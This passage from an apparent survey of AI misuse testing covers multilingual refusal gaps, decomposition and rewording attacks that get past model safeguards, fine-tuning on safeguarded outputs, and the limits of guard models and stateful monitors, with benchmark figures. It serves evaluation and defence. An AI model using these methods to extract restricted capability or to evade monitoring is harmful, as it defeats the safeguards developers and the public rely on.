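The choice of layer may also matter, because a measurement at one layer can miss a signal that is stronger at another. The main LoDNA results come from layer 16. In Ivanova's larger model, English worked best at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25.

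The negative shares are harder to explain, because they mean that harmful requests scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite in Swahili and Amharic with models from the same families, and for Qwen they used layer 15, next to the LoDNA layer. But they computed their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, and they used different requests. The choice of requests could matter a lot, since their classifiers were less reliable for subtler harms such as privacy leaks and misleading information. Applying both measures to the same requests would show whether the disagreement is real.

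*Minionese* offers a plausible compromise, in which harm remains readable in moderately low-resource languages but becomes much less so in the rarest ones. However, it classified most cases as "mixed", with weak signals for both harm and refusal, and found none with a strong harm signal and only the refusal missing. The three failures may therefore be matters of degree, and several can occur at once. For example, a model that only partly understands a request may detect some harm, but not enough to refuse.

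Minionese also tested code-switching, transliteration and text translated back and forth several times, and suggested a different internal cause for some of these changes. Those explanations remain hypotheses because the paper's main internal measurements cover only ordinary translation. It counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, and its automatic coherence checks could have passed fluent nonsense.

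### What each diagnosis means for repair and testing

A comprehension failure is mainly a problem of language ability, so more safety examples won't help much if the model can't understand them. Testers should repeat the whole test when a new version understands the language better, because it may start giving usable answers to harmful requests before it learns to refuse them.

Fixing a recognition failure calls for training on harmful and harmless examples in the affected language. These are hard to get for much the same reasons as good test translations, and *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that language models often refuse to write the harmful ones. To detect this failure, testers need closely matched pairs of requests, including some in which the harm isn't obvious from the topic.

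An action failure may be easier to repair, because the developer can strengthen a signal that the model already has. The repair still needs some examples in the target language. For Llama, Aziz and colleagues found that a classifier adjusted only on high-resource languages reduced the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 to 19.0 points. Adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language raised the gap to 41.5. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) instead trains internal pathways that several languages share, and reports that this didn't make the model refuse harmless requests excessively.

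The right repair may differ between models even in the same language. In the Aziz study, better classification would address most of Gemma's remaining failures but fewer than a third of Qwen's, on average across the low-resource languages.

Testers can narrow down the cause without access to the model's activations. The school could first check that its tutor answers harmless Tamil questions well, then ask the tutor in a separate conversation whether the student's message requests Friday's answers. If the tutor passes both checks but still gives students the answers, an action failure is the most likely explanation. If it passes only the first, the school should suspect a recognition failure and collect more Tamil examples of what the tutor must withhold.

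## Passing a request through a second model

In the tests described so far, the protected model received the whole request in some form and a judge labelled its response. A second model can change the request beforehand, combine several of the protected model's responses afterwards, or learn from responses that nobody would object to. The restricted content may then appear somewhere other than in the response the judge labels.

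### What the second model does

Having a second model reword the request tests the same restriction as an ordinary rewording test. The tutor must withhold Friday's answers even if the student's own chatbot has rephrased the question, and any failure appears in the tutor's response. A refusal test with fixed variants can still miss such a failure, because a second model can write a new version after each refusal. Each new version also needs the usual check of intent.

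Combining answers is a different problem. Suppose a student has a leaked copy of Friday's questions and a weaker chatbot that has no rule about exams but is bad at chemistry. The student asks the tutor only how to balance equations and work out concentrations, which it would explain to anyone, and the weaker chatbot uses the explanations to write an answer key. This is decomposition, and Russinovich and colleagues' "capability laundering" is a form of it. The restriction under test now covers an outcome (the student having the key) as well as the messages that ask for it. A judge who reads the tutor's responses one at a time will label them all safe, since the key appears only in the other chatbot's output. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a strong safeguarded model and a weaker, less restricted one could together complete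 harmful tasks much more often than either could alone.

A second model can also learn from the protected one. Someone might train the weaker chatbot on thousands of the tutor's ordinary chemistry explanations until it can solve the exam without help. Withholding the exam answers may therefore not keep the underlying skill from reaching a model that has no restrictions. Refusal tests of the tutor can't detect this failure, because the tutor receives only legitimate requests and the second model produces the exam answers. The tester has to examine the second model before and after its training. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between the open model and an unrestricted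 frontier model. As an invented example, if the weaker chatbot scored 30% on an exam and an unrestricted tutor scored 80%, closing 40% of the gap would raise the chatbot's score to 50%.

### Measuring misuse uplift

If the weaker model can already do most of a harmful task alone, the protected model's help adds little. A test of decomposition therefore has to measure the protected model's misuse uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could do without it.

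Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, designed an evaluation around this quantity. They call it Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, or BSD, because they also wanted to test stateful monitoring, which looks for misuse across a user's whole series of requests. Their misuse rate is the share of harmful tasks that someone completes. If *W* is a weak model without safeguards and *S* a strong model with them, the uplift is

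uplift = misuse rate(*W* with *S*) − misuse rate(*W* alone)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weaker chatbot gets 10 of 40 exam questions right alone and 18 with the tutor's explanations. The uplift is 45% − 25% = 20 percentage points. If the chatbot got 38 right alone, the tutor could add at most 5 percentage points, no matter how freely it answered.

The formula gives a useful result only if the test questions meet three criteria:

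- Weak models can't answer them. Otherwise there is nothing for the strong model to add.
- Strong models with safeguards refuse them. Otherwise a user could simply ask.
- Strong models without safeguards can answer them. Otherwise a failed attempt could mean that the question is impossible.

Standard test sets each fail one of the first two requirements. With little prompting, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B completed more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, which leaves hardly any room for uplift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice set on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, without refusing. They did so because its creators deliberately limited it to topics that are close to the truly dangerous ones but not among them.

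### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

Brown and colleagues generated new questions by machine and filtered them in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 turned WMDP biology questions into harder and more dangerous ones, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. Several strong models without safeguards answered each candidate. The researchers kept only those on which all the models agreed, and took the shared answer as correct.
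3. They kept only the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused.
4. They kept only the questions that an ensemble of two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs.

This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. The paper's appendix gives a different total of 7,500 candidates, from three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. These rounds yielded 57 questions, and the researchers removed the seven most similar to others.

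The researchers then checked whether the questions were difficult. They took ten models that rarely refuse, tested them on BSD and several other biology tests, and ranked them by general performance. The ranking on BSD had a correlation of 0.94 with the general ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for WMDP was 0.11. The filters guarantee some of BSD's agreement, though, because they kept only questions that strong models could agree on and weak ones got wrong.

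The same process produced a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions. Uplift was lower on these, partly because models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

### Asking directly and asking in parts

In the decomposition tests, Qwen2.5-7B was the weak model. It broke each question into parts, the strong model answered the parts, and Qwen chose the final answer. The table compares this method with asking the strong model the whole question.

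| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Decomposition | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Increase over asking directly | 38.6 points | 44.0 points |
| Increase over guessing (25%) | 16.6 points | 20.3 points |

The third row doesn't measure the uplift, because a person whose question Claude refused could still guess. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The models scored far below that when asked directly because the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude's score of 3.0% therefore doesn't mean that it knows less biology than someone who guesses.

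The uplift should be measured from the weak model's score without help. Brown and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B as close to random guessing on these questions, so the last row is a fair estimate of the uplift, and its value is less than half that of the row above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct score was also bound to be low, because the researchers had chosen questions that it refused. They did not use GPT-5 to filter the questions, so its 1.3% score is better evidence that safeguarded models refuse them.

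Even the last row may overstate how much the strong model helped, because breaking a question into parts could help Qwen think, whoever answers them. When Qwen did all the work itself, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of parts. Compared with the top of that range, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 8.4 points and GPT-5 added 12.1, or about four and six questions out of 50.

Another experiment in the paper supports the view that the strong model's knowledge matters. The strong model was willing to answer WMDP questions, and splitting them gave worse results than asking them directly. Splitting therefore seems to help only when it gets past a refusal.

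Refusal figures can also conflict with scores. Brown and colleagues write that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, refused more than 90% of the questions, but its direct score was 31.3%. A model that refused that many questions couldn't have scored more than 10%.

#### Decomposition against rewording

The same 50 questions allow a comparison with PAIR, an automated method in which a second model rewords the question. Each method could call the strong model at most 12 times per question. The refined version of decomposition used a weak model further trained to split harmless questions.

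| Strong model | Reworded by a second model | Decomposition | Refined decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.3% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.7% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 84.7% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 46.0% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| o1-preview | 74.0% | 60.4% | 64.0% |

Ordinary decomposition did better than rewording on three models and worse on the other three. Brown and colleagues suggest that decomposition does better where safeguards are strongest, because the separate parts don't trigger them, and that rewording works well enough where safeguards are weak.

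However, the scoring probably favours decomposition. A refused rewording counts as wrong, whereas decomposition always ends with an answer from a weak model that doesn't refuse and will sometimes guess correctly. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused even half of the reworded questions, guessing on those would add about 12 points to the score for rewording, enough to put it ahead of decomposition. A fairer test would follow every refusal with a guess, whatever the method.

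### Detecting decomposition

BSD also measures whether a developer could notice the misuse. Brown and colleagues split BSD and WMDP questions into parts and tested whether detectors could tell the BSD parts, which counted as harmful, from the WMDP parts, which counted as harmless. This is demanding because both sets of questions cover similar topics, so a detector can't succeed just by reacting to the subject.

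The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, judged one message at a time.

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Parts of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard, trained on 20% of the test prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training helped with both, but the parts remained harder to detect. The training also favoured the defender unusually strongly, because the defender had examples produced by the same method being tested.

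For stateful monitoring, the researchers kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages and gave them to a classifier together. This raised the AUC on decomposition from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model seems to have been better at detecting what the messages had in common. Keeping the most suspicious messages also worked better than keeping the most recent ones when the harmful parts were a small share of a user's requests.

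AUC can make a detector look more practical than it is. The researchers also set the detectors to catch 90% of harmful cases and measured what share of the alarms were correct. With message-by-message screening, 15.6% were correct when one request in ten was harmful, but only 0.3% were when one in 1,000 was. With stateful monitoring, the share stayed between 13.0% and 18.7%, even at one in 4,000. The difference is large, but it may partly reflect what the detectors counted, since message-by-message screening appears to flag messages and stateful monitoring flags users.

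A stateful monitor with these results still raises roughly four to seven false alarms for every correct one. The paper labels the share of alarms that were wrong "FPR", which normally stands for false positive rate, the share of *harmless* cases that a detector flags. Its "FPR" of 81.3% means that about four out of five alarms were wrong, not that the monitor flagged four out of five innocent users. How many innocent users it flags depends on how common attackers are. On a real service, attackers would probably be much rarer than in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be wrong.

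The monitor must also be able to link the requests to one person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone could spread them over several accounts, although opening accounts takes effort and may itself attract attention. Their test measures only whether the monitor flags a user. Later benchmarks, such as the one in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), also measure whether it does so in time.

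### How much the 50 questions can show

With so few questions, each one is worth two percentage points. If every question counts once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 41.6% has a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 55%, and the low end is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers repeated most attacks five times, which narrows the interval somewhat but can't make up for having so few questions. The refined method's gain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 41.6% to 46.0%, is about two questions. The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure, because decomposition scored well above 25% on all six models in the table and on GPT-5.

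The answer key is a more serious worry, because no biologist wrote it. If the strong models all shared a mistake, the difficulty filter would tend to keep the faulty question, since a weak model that chose the correct option would be marked wrong. Such a question could also exaggerate the uplift, because the strong model's explanations would lead the weak model to the same mistake and the test would count it as a success. Only about one candidate in a hundred survived, so a fault that was rare among the candidates could be fairly common among the final 50. A few experts could check 50 questions quickly, and their corrections would make the results considerably more convincing.

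Multiple-choice questions also test much less than a harmful project requires. They list the right answer among four options, whereas a person planning such a project has to find the answer, act on it and notice mistakes along the way.

#### The weak model as a stand-in for a person

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can be a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. Using one makes the test quick to repeat, but nobody has shown that the tutor's explanations would help a confused student as much as they help Qwen. A person can do experiments and ask a friend, but may misread an explanation that a model would use correctly.

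The alternative is to test people directly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviews such studies, including one in which 100 participants, 25 per condition, did research tasks related to creating biological threats. That study found no significant uplift, but groups of 25 can easily miss a moderate effect, which is one reason researchers look for cheaper substitutes.

#### Weak models that soon date

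Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and people can now download much better ones. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four larger open models as the weak model.

| Weak model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

GPT-5 did not measurably improve Qwen3-235B's performance. The large gains for Kimi and Llama are overstated because both models refused some of the questions when working alone, which lowered their baselines. This is the same problem as before, but now it affects the weak model. Modest extra training can remove an open model's refusals, so the proper baseline is the model with its refusals removed.

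The questions no longer meet the first criterion when the weak model can answer 73% of them, so BSD's original figures apply only to one pair of models at one time. The misuse rate with GPT-5 rose from 45% with the smallest Qwen model to more than 70% with all four larger ones, so the fall in uplift doesn't mean that the danger has passed. Uplift fell only because more of the ability was already available elsewhere. A developer that reported a small uplift could correctly say that its own model added little, but that wouldn't reassure a government worried about the total risk.

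A tester can deal with this by repeating the measurement whenever a better open model appears. Jones and colleagues draw the same conclusion for developers, since each new release creates new combinations with models already in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns that comparing a model with existing tools at release doesn't settle how much harm it could enable later, and recommends specifying in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

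Brown and colleagues argue that uplift could persist even if open models caught up. A company's service may run the same model much faster than a person's own computer can, or connect it to private data and tools. A multiple-choice test would miss these advantages because it measures only whether the final answer is right.

### Evidence from longer tasks

Two 2026 studies do not use multiple-choice questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven models as agents that could use tools such as databases, file storage and messaging. Its test set, DecompBench, has 253 harmful workplace tasks, nearly half of which involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. GPT-4o split each task into an average of six parts. The agent received the parts one at a time, with no memory of the earlier ones. The results built up in a simulated company's computer systems,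 so no second model had to combine them.

| | Whole task | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six models | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Completed, six models | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, so the finding isn't confined to the older models in BSD. The drop in refusals is steeper than it may appear, because a split task gave the agent more chances to refuse and counted as refused if the agent declined any one part.

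Splitting a task seems to make it easier as well as less suspicious. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, the Qwen model completed about 21% when they were whole and about 33% when they were split. Some of the rise in completed tasks for the other six models may therefore have nothing to do with their refusals.

DecompBench also includes a weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals, which completed none of the tasks when given them whole. That satisfies BSD's first criterion but doesn't measure the uplift, because the weak model never received the tasks in parts. It might have completed some of them by following GPT-4o's plan.

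*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses graded scales instead of a yes-or-no result. When testers presented a task as harmless parts, the responses scored on average 0.86 points higher for how far a user could act on them, and 1.20 points higher for the information they gave, than when the request was openly malicious. For Claude Sonnet 4, the first score rose from 1.25 to 2.03. Some of the increase may come from hiding the purpose rather than from splitting the task.

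### Whether answering a harmless part is a failure

The student in the earlier example got a key partly because the tutor explained how to balance equations. It is hard to say what the tutor did wrong, because teaching chemistry is its job, and refusing to explain equations in the week of an exam would let down every honest student in the class. Under Broomfield and colleagues' definition, a question about equations isn't equivalent to a request for the key, because it is less harmful.

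DecompBench supports this view. Three guard models, which saw each part without the rest of the task, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 agreed with between 94.7% and 98.7% of the labels, depending on the guard model. If informed readers see nothing wrong with a request, refusing it is over-refusal. Jones and colleagues stress that this kind of misuse doesn't circumvent a model's safety training, because the model is working as its developer intended. They also accept that the benefits of some abilities may outweigh the harm those abilities make possible. For example, a model that is good at explaining server logs could help both an attacker and the people defending the server.

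The argument on the other side is that the school's restriction is meant to make students sit the exam without the answers. If a student gets the answer key with the tutor's help, the restriction has failed, and a report that the tutor refused 100% of requests for the key would be falsely reassuring. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm, and that developers therefore need definitions of safety that go beyond a single model's outputs. The guard models' 97% can also support this side, since it means that screening messages one at a time would let nearly all the parts through.

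The strength of this argument depends on what the protected model did and what it could have known. In BSD, the strong model supplied information and another model used it. In DecompBench, the agent itself changed the records, so it did more than supply information. But Kothamasu and colleagues deliberately cleared its memory between parts, so it had little chance to recognize the overall task. If the same agent had received all the parts in one conversation and still completed the task, it would be much more reasonable to call that a failure of the model. When the parts arrive in separate conversations from one account, only the developer can connect them, so the failure is one of monitoring. When they arrive from unrelated accounts or go to different companies' models, perhaps nobody can connect them.

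The label "harmful" in BSD's detection test needs the same care, because it describes the question that a part came from, and some parts may be ordinary biology that anyone could ask about. A detector that treated those parts as harmless would be marked wrong, even though a biology teacher would agree with it. This probably explains some of the low AUC for single messages, and it limits how much any message-by-message detector could improve.

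Testers should therefore assess separately (1) whether the model should have answered each part and (2) whether the combined result is unsafe and how much the protected model added to it. They can judge the first by comparing the parts with similar questions from ordinary users. A drop in refusals from 90% for whole tasks to 10% for their parts isn't enough to answer either question, because a model that refused every harmful task and answered every harmless question would show an even larger drop.

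## Testing the protections, and what they cost harmless users

If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Tamil, its developer can retrain the model, put a guard model in front of it or monitor users' whole histories. Any of these protections can appear to work just by refusing more requests of every kind, so a test needs to measure both the share of restricted requests the protection stops and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

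*PowerBench* (2026) cites earlier results in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. Guard models and monitors usually give each request a suspicion score, and the developer sets the trade-off directly by choosing the score at which to block a request. Lowering this threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more honest users. If one guard catches 95% of requests for exam answers and another catches 85%, a school can't tell which is better until it sets both to the same false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests they flag).

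### Why small false-alarm rates matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students send the tutor 20,000 messages a week and 20 of them ask for withheld answers. A guard catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 18 requests for answers but also blocks about 200 harmless messages, so only about one in 12 blocked messages asks for withheld answers.

If *m* is the share of messages that are misuse, *d* the share of misuse that the guard catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

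share of blocks that are correct = *md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

| Misuse per 1,000 messages | False-alarm rate | Misuse stopped | Harmless messages blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 180 | 198 | 47.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 18 | 200 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 18 | 20 | 47.4% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same rates for a defence against deepfakes. When misuse is this rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. Catching all 20 harmful requests would stop only two more, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would let through about 180 harmless messages that the guard now blocks.

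How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. 200 a week may be tolerable if the tutor just asks the student what they are working on, but not if it tells the head teacher each time that a student tried to cheat. Developers rarely know how common misuse is, so *Evaluating Deception* recommends calculating the share of interventions that are correct across a plausible range of misuse rates.

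Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector with an AUC of 0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with that score, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, it would raise about 250. The result also depended on which harmless cases the test included, because the detector flagged those that resembled attacks more often than ordinary ones.

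*Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of each kind of attack that a detector catches at a strict false-alarm limit, and the detector's actual false-alarm rate on realistic traffic. For rewording and translation, this means reporting a separate figure for each form of rewording and each language.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Easy questions understate how often a protection refuses harmless requests, since almost any protection will let through "When is the exam?" XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used test sets, measure how often models refuse safe requests, and XSTest includes many with words that suggest harm. A similar control for the tutor would be "Which key do I press to submit my answers?", which is harmless but contains both "key" and "answers".

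Harmful and harmless items should also match in topic, length and style, so that a guard can't pass by reacting to the subject alone. The harmless items need the same translations and paraphrases as the harmful ones. Otherwise, if refusals rise in Tamil, a tester can't tell whether the tutor has become better at recognising forbidden requests or more reluctant to answer anything in Tamil. Testers should run the same test on the model without the protection, because rewording alone can add refusals, as it did for 6% to 18% of the harmless requests in the five-form study.

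It also helps to know whether the model or a separate classifier refused a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examined refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests. For Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused another 6.2%, so retraining the model could have removed only about a quarter of the false refusals.

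Counting refusal phrases would have given the wrong totals. On the study's full set of prompts, phrase counting put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refused more conversationally, phrase counting gave 7.0% and the judge gave 11.5%.

### Safety training in several languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether teaching a model to refuse in one language also makes it refuse in others. The researchers built RefusEU, a set of machine-written harmful questions in 12 European languages. Each question comes with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful response as the rejected one. They removed the existing safety behaviour from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and retrained them on different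 mixes of languages.

For both models, training on all 12 languages equally gave the lowest average attack success rate, and training on six high-resource languages was a strong second. English-only training left notably higher rates in the low-resource languages, especially for the larger model. Results for closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech, tended to rise and fall together, so some training probably transfers between similar languages.

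The training sets differed in size, which complicates this comparison. The English set had 2,889 examples, the six-language set 17,334 and the full set 34,668. The results show that the English set wasn't enough, but a much larger English set might have done better.

RefusEU also rewards the model only for refusing, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse too much. Scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, fell by less than 0.006, which suggests the models kept their general knowledge. But a model could keep its score and still start refusing harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues reported refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately for every group of languages, and the same check would make the RefusEU results much easier to interpret.

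### A self-check and a filter in ten languages

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two cheap defences on six models in ten languages. One was an added instruction telling the model to check its own response for harm. The researchers reported its effect as a percentage of the original unsafe rate. Converted back into unsafe rates, the results for the 200 plain HarmBench requests include these:

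| Model | English, before → after | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% → 0% | 8.0% → 0% | 4.0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% → 0% | 1.5% → 0% | 2.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 38.0% → 29.5% | 49.5% → 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% → 11.5% | 54.0% → 59.5% | 50.0% → 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% → 8.0% | 15.5% → 4.0% | 35.5% → 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 44.5% → 36.0% | 47.5% → 36.0% |

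The self-check almost eliminated unsafe responses from the two commercial models but made three of the four open models less safe in English. Atil and colleagues suspect that weaker models are worse at following the instruction. An English-only test could have led a developer to underestimate or overestimate the benefit of the self-check. It made Qwen2.5 14B less safe in English but safer in Bengali and Telugu. It also cut Llama 3.1 70B's unsafe rate by half in English, but by less than a third in Telugu.

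The study doesn't show how the self-check affected harmless users, because both test sets contain only harmful requests. GPT-4o would have earned the same perfect scores if the self-check had made it refuse everything. GPT-4o also judged the responses, including its own.

The other defence was a small classifier that filtered responses, which the researchers trained on responses from Qwen2.5 7B. For the best versions, 83% to 87% of flags were correct on other responses from that model. On the other five models' responses to plain requests, the best version still caught 89% of the unsafe responses, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Base rates may explain part of this drop, since those five models gave fewer unsafe responses on average than Qwen2.5 7B did.

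### Guard models and the languages they claim to cover

Some guard models are said to cover many languages, including 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation from English. The paper tests whether five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, can tell harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. These tests concern content moderation, and the gaps may be different for requests to a chatbot.

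The same guard can also score very differently on two multilingual tests. Developers often report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, and equals 1 for a perfect guard. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival guard, reports that one version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 on translated prompts and 0.52 on toxic prompts collected in many languages. WildGuard fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Language alone may not explain these drops, because the tests differ in content as well as origin, and F1 changes with the share of harmful items. Still, either test by itself would give a poor idea of how well the guard works.

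The comparison also found that several guards flagged too few harmful requests in languages other than English. Accuracy figures can hide this when most messages are harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* warns that if a developer reports only false alarms, the language its system reads worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. In the paper's tests, one system raised the most false alarms and missed the most harm in the same language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the rates of both false alarms and missed harm for each language.

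English results are a particularly poor guide to how guard models perform in other languages. Every family of guard models in *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, scored highest in English. *MrGuard* (2025) found that two guards trained on English data did well in English and much worse in other languages. But multilingual training may close most of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.891 for screening English requests and an average only 0.012 lower in ten Indian languages. *CREST* (2025) claims similar performance even in low-resource languages that were missing from its training. Both sets of figures come from the guards' developers, so independent tests on data from other sources would be more convincing.

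Models also refuse harmless requests more often in some languages than in others. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate, a legitimate task that models sometimes refuse. False refusals were substantially more common in Spanish, and sentence length didn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that informal language and idioms are the cause.

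### Translating everything into English first

Because guards often work best in English, the school could translate every message into English and screen the translation. It would then need only one guard, which it could test thoroughly.

The risk is that the guard and the tutor receive different texts. If a mistranslation like those Zhang and colleagues found in MultiJail turns a request for the answer key into a harmless question, the guard will let it through, and the tutor, which receives the original, may provide the exam answers. Atil and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that their judge was more accurate when given responses in the original language, but they give no figures.

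Using a small language model as the translator would be especially risky. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages, compared with 60.1% to 94.7% for the study's other models. A model that can't tell what a request is for is unlikely to translate it well. Dedicated translation software may do better than either group of models.

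RefusEU finds that, for the smaller Llama model, translating questions from low-resource languages into English, answering them in English and translating the answers back worked better than responding directly. This result concerns the quality of the answers, not how well a guard could screen the questions.

The school could screen both versions and block a message if either looked suspicious. This would catch some requests that checking only one version would miss, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the two together would flag between 1% and 2%. Translation makes sense as an extra check where the translation software is good and the guard is weak in the original language, but guards are often weakest in the languages with the worst translations.

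### Monitoring a series of requests

Developers can use stateful monitoring, which evaluates a user's requests together, to look for decomposition that message-by-message guards miss. For example, a stateful monitor might detect that a student's questions over one evening follow the order of a leaked exam paper.

BSD had already suggested that stateful monitoring helps. Pramod and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in October 2026, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The decomposition part started from 582 harmful tasks, each split into several requests, and 583 harmless ones. The monitors were mostly ordinary language models told to rate how suspicious each step was.

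All nine models tested with both methods did better when given the whole history than when given only the current message, with AUC rising by 0.033 to 0.089. The table gives results for one of them, Gemma 4, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of the harmless conversations.

| | Current message only | Whole history, judging the tasks | Whole history, judging the agent's latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
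| AUC | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 78.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| First flag during the harmful stage | 33.4% | 16.6% | 43.3% |
| Refused twins flagged | 28.1% | 95.1% | 46.9% |

The last row comes from a control in which the researchers copied each harmful conversation up to the agent's first harmful step, then replaced that step with a refusal. In these "twins", the user is still pursuing a harmful goal, unlike in ordinary harmless conversations, but the agent never does the harm. Apart from two unusual cases, the guard models and the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 15% to 57% of the twins. The monitor that judged the tasks together flagged 82% to 99% on nine of ten models, and usually rated the refusal as highly suspicious.

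Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the monitor's purpose. If it is meant to stop an agent from doing harm, they waste reviewers' time, because the agent was about to refuse anyway. A flag may be justified if the monitor is meant to find people trying to misuse the service. The monitor that gained 0.033 to 0.089 from seeing the whole history also flagged nearly all the twins, so a developer should decide which purpose matters before choosing it.

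Most early flags came before the agent had done anything the researchers counted as harmful. The researchers examined 21 of these flags and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, so many early flags were reasonable suspicions rather than errors.

The 10% limit on false alarms is a bigger obstacle to practical use. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught 95.6% of harmful conversations at this limit would raise about 105 false alarms for every correct one. Lowering the limit to 2% left five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and threat with no usable threshold.

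The transcripts are also synthetic. Gemma generated the agent's side of every conversation and simulated its tool results. Monitor models from several developers performed better when given the whole history, but real conversations may be harder to judge.

#### Linking separate accounts

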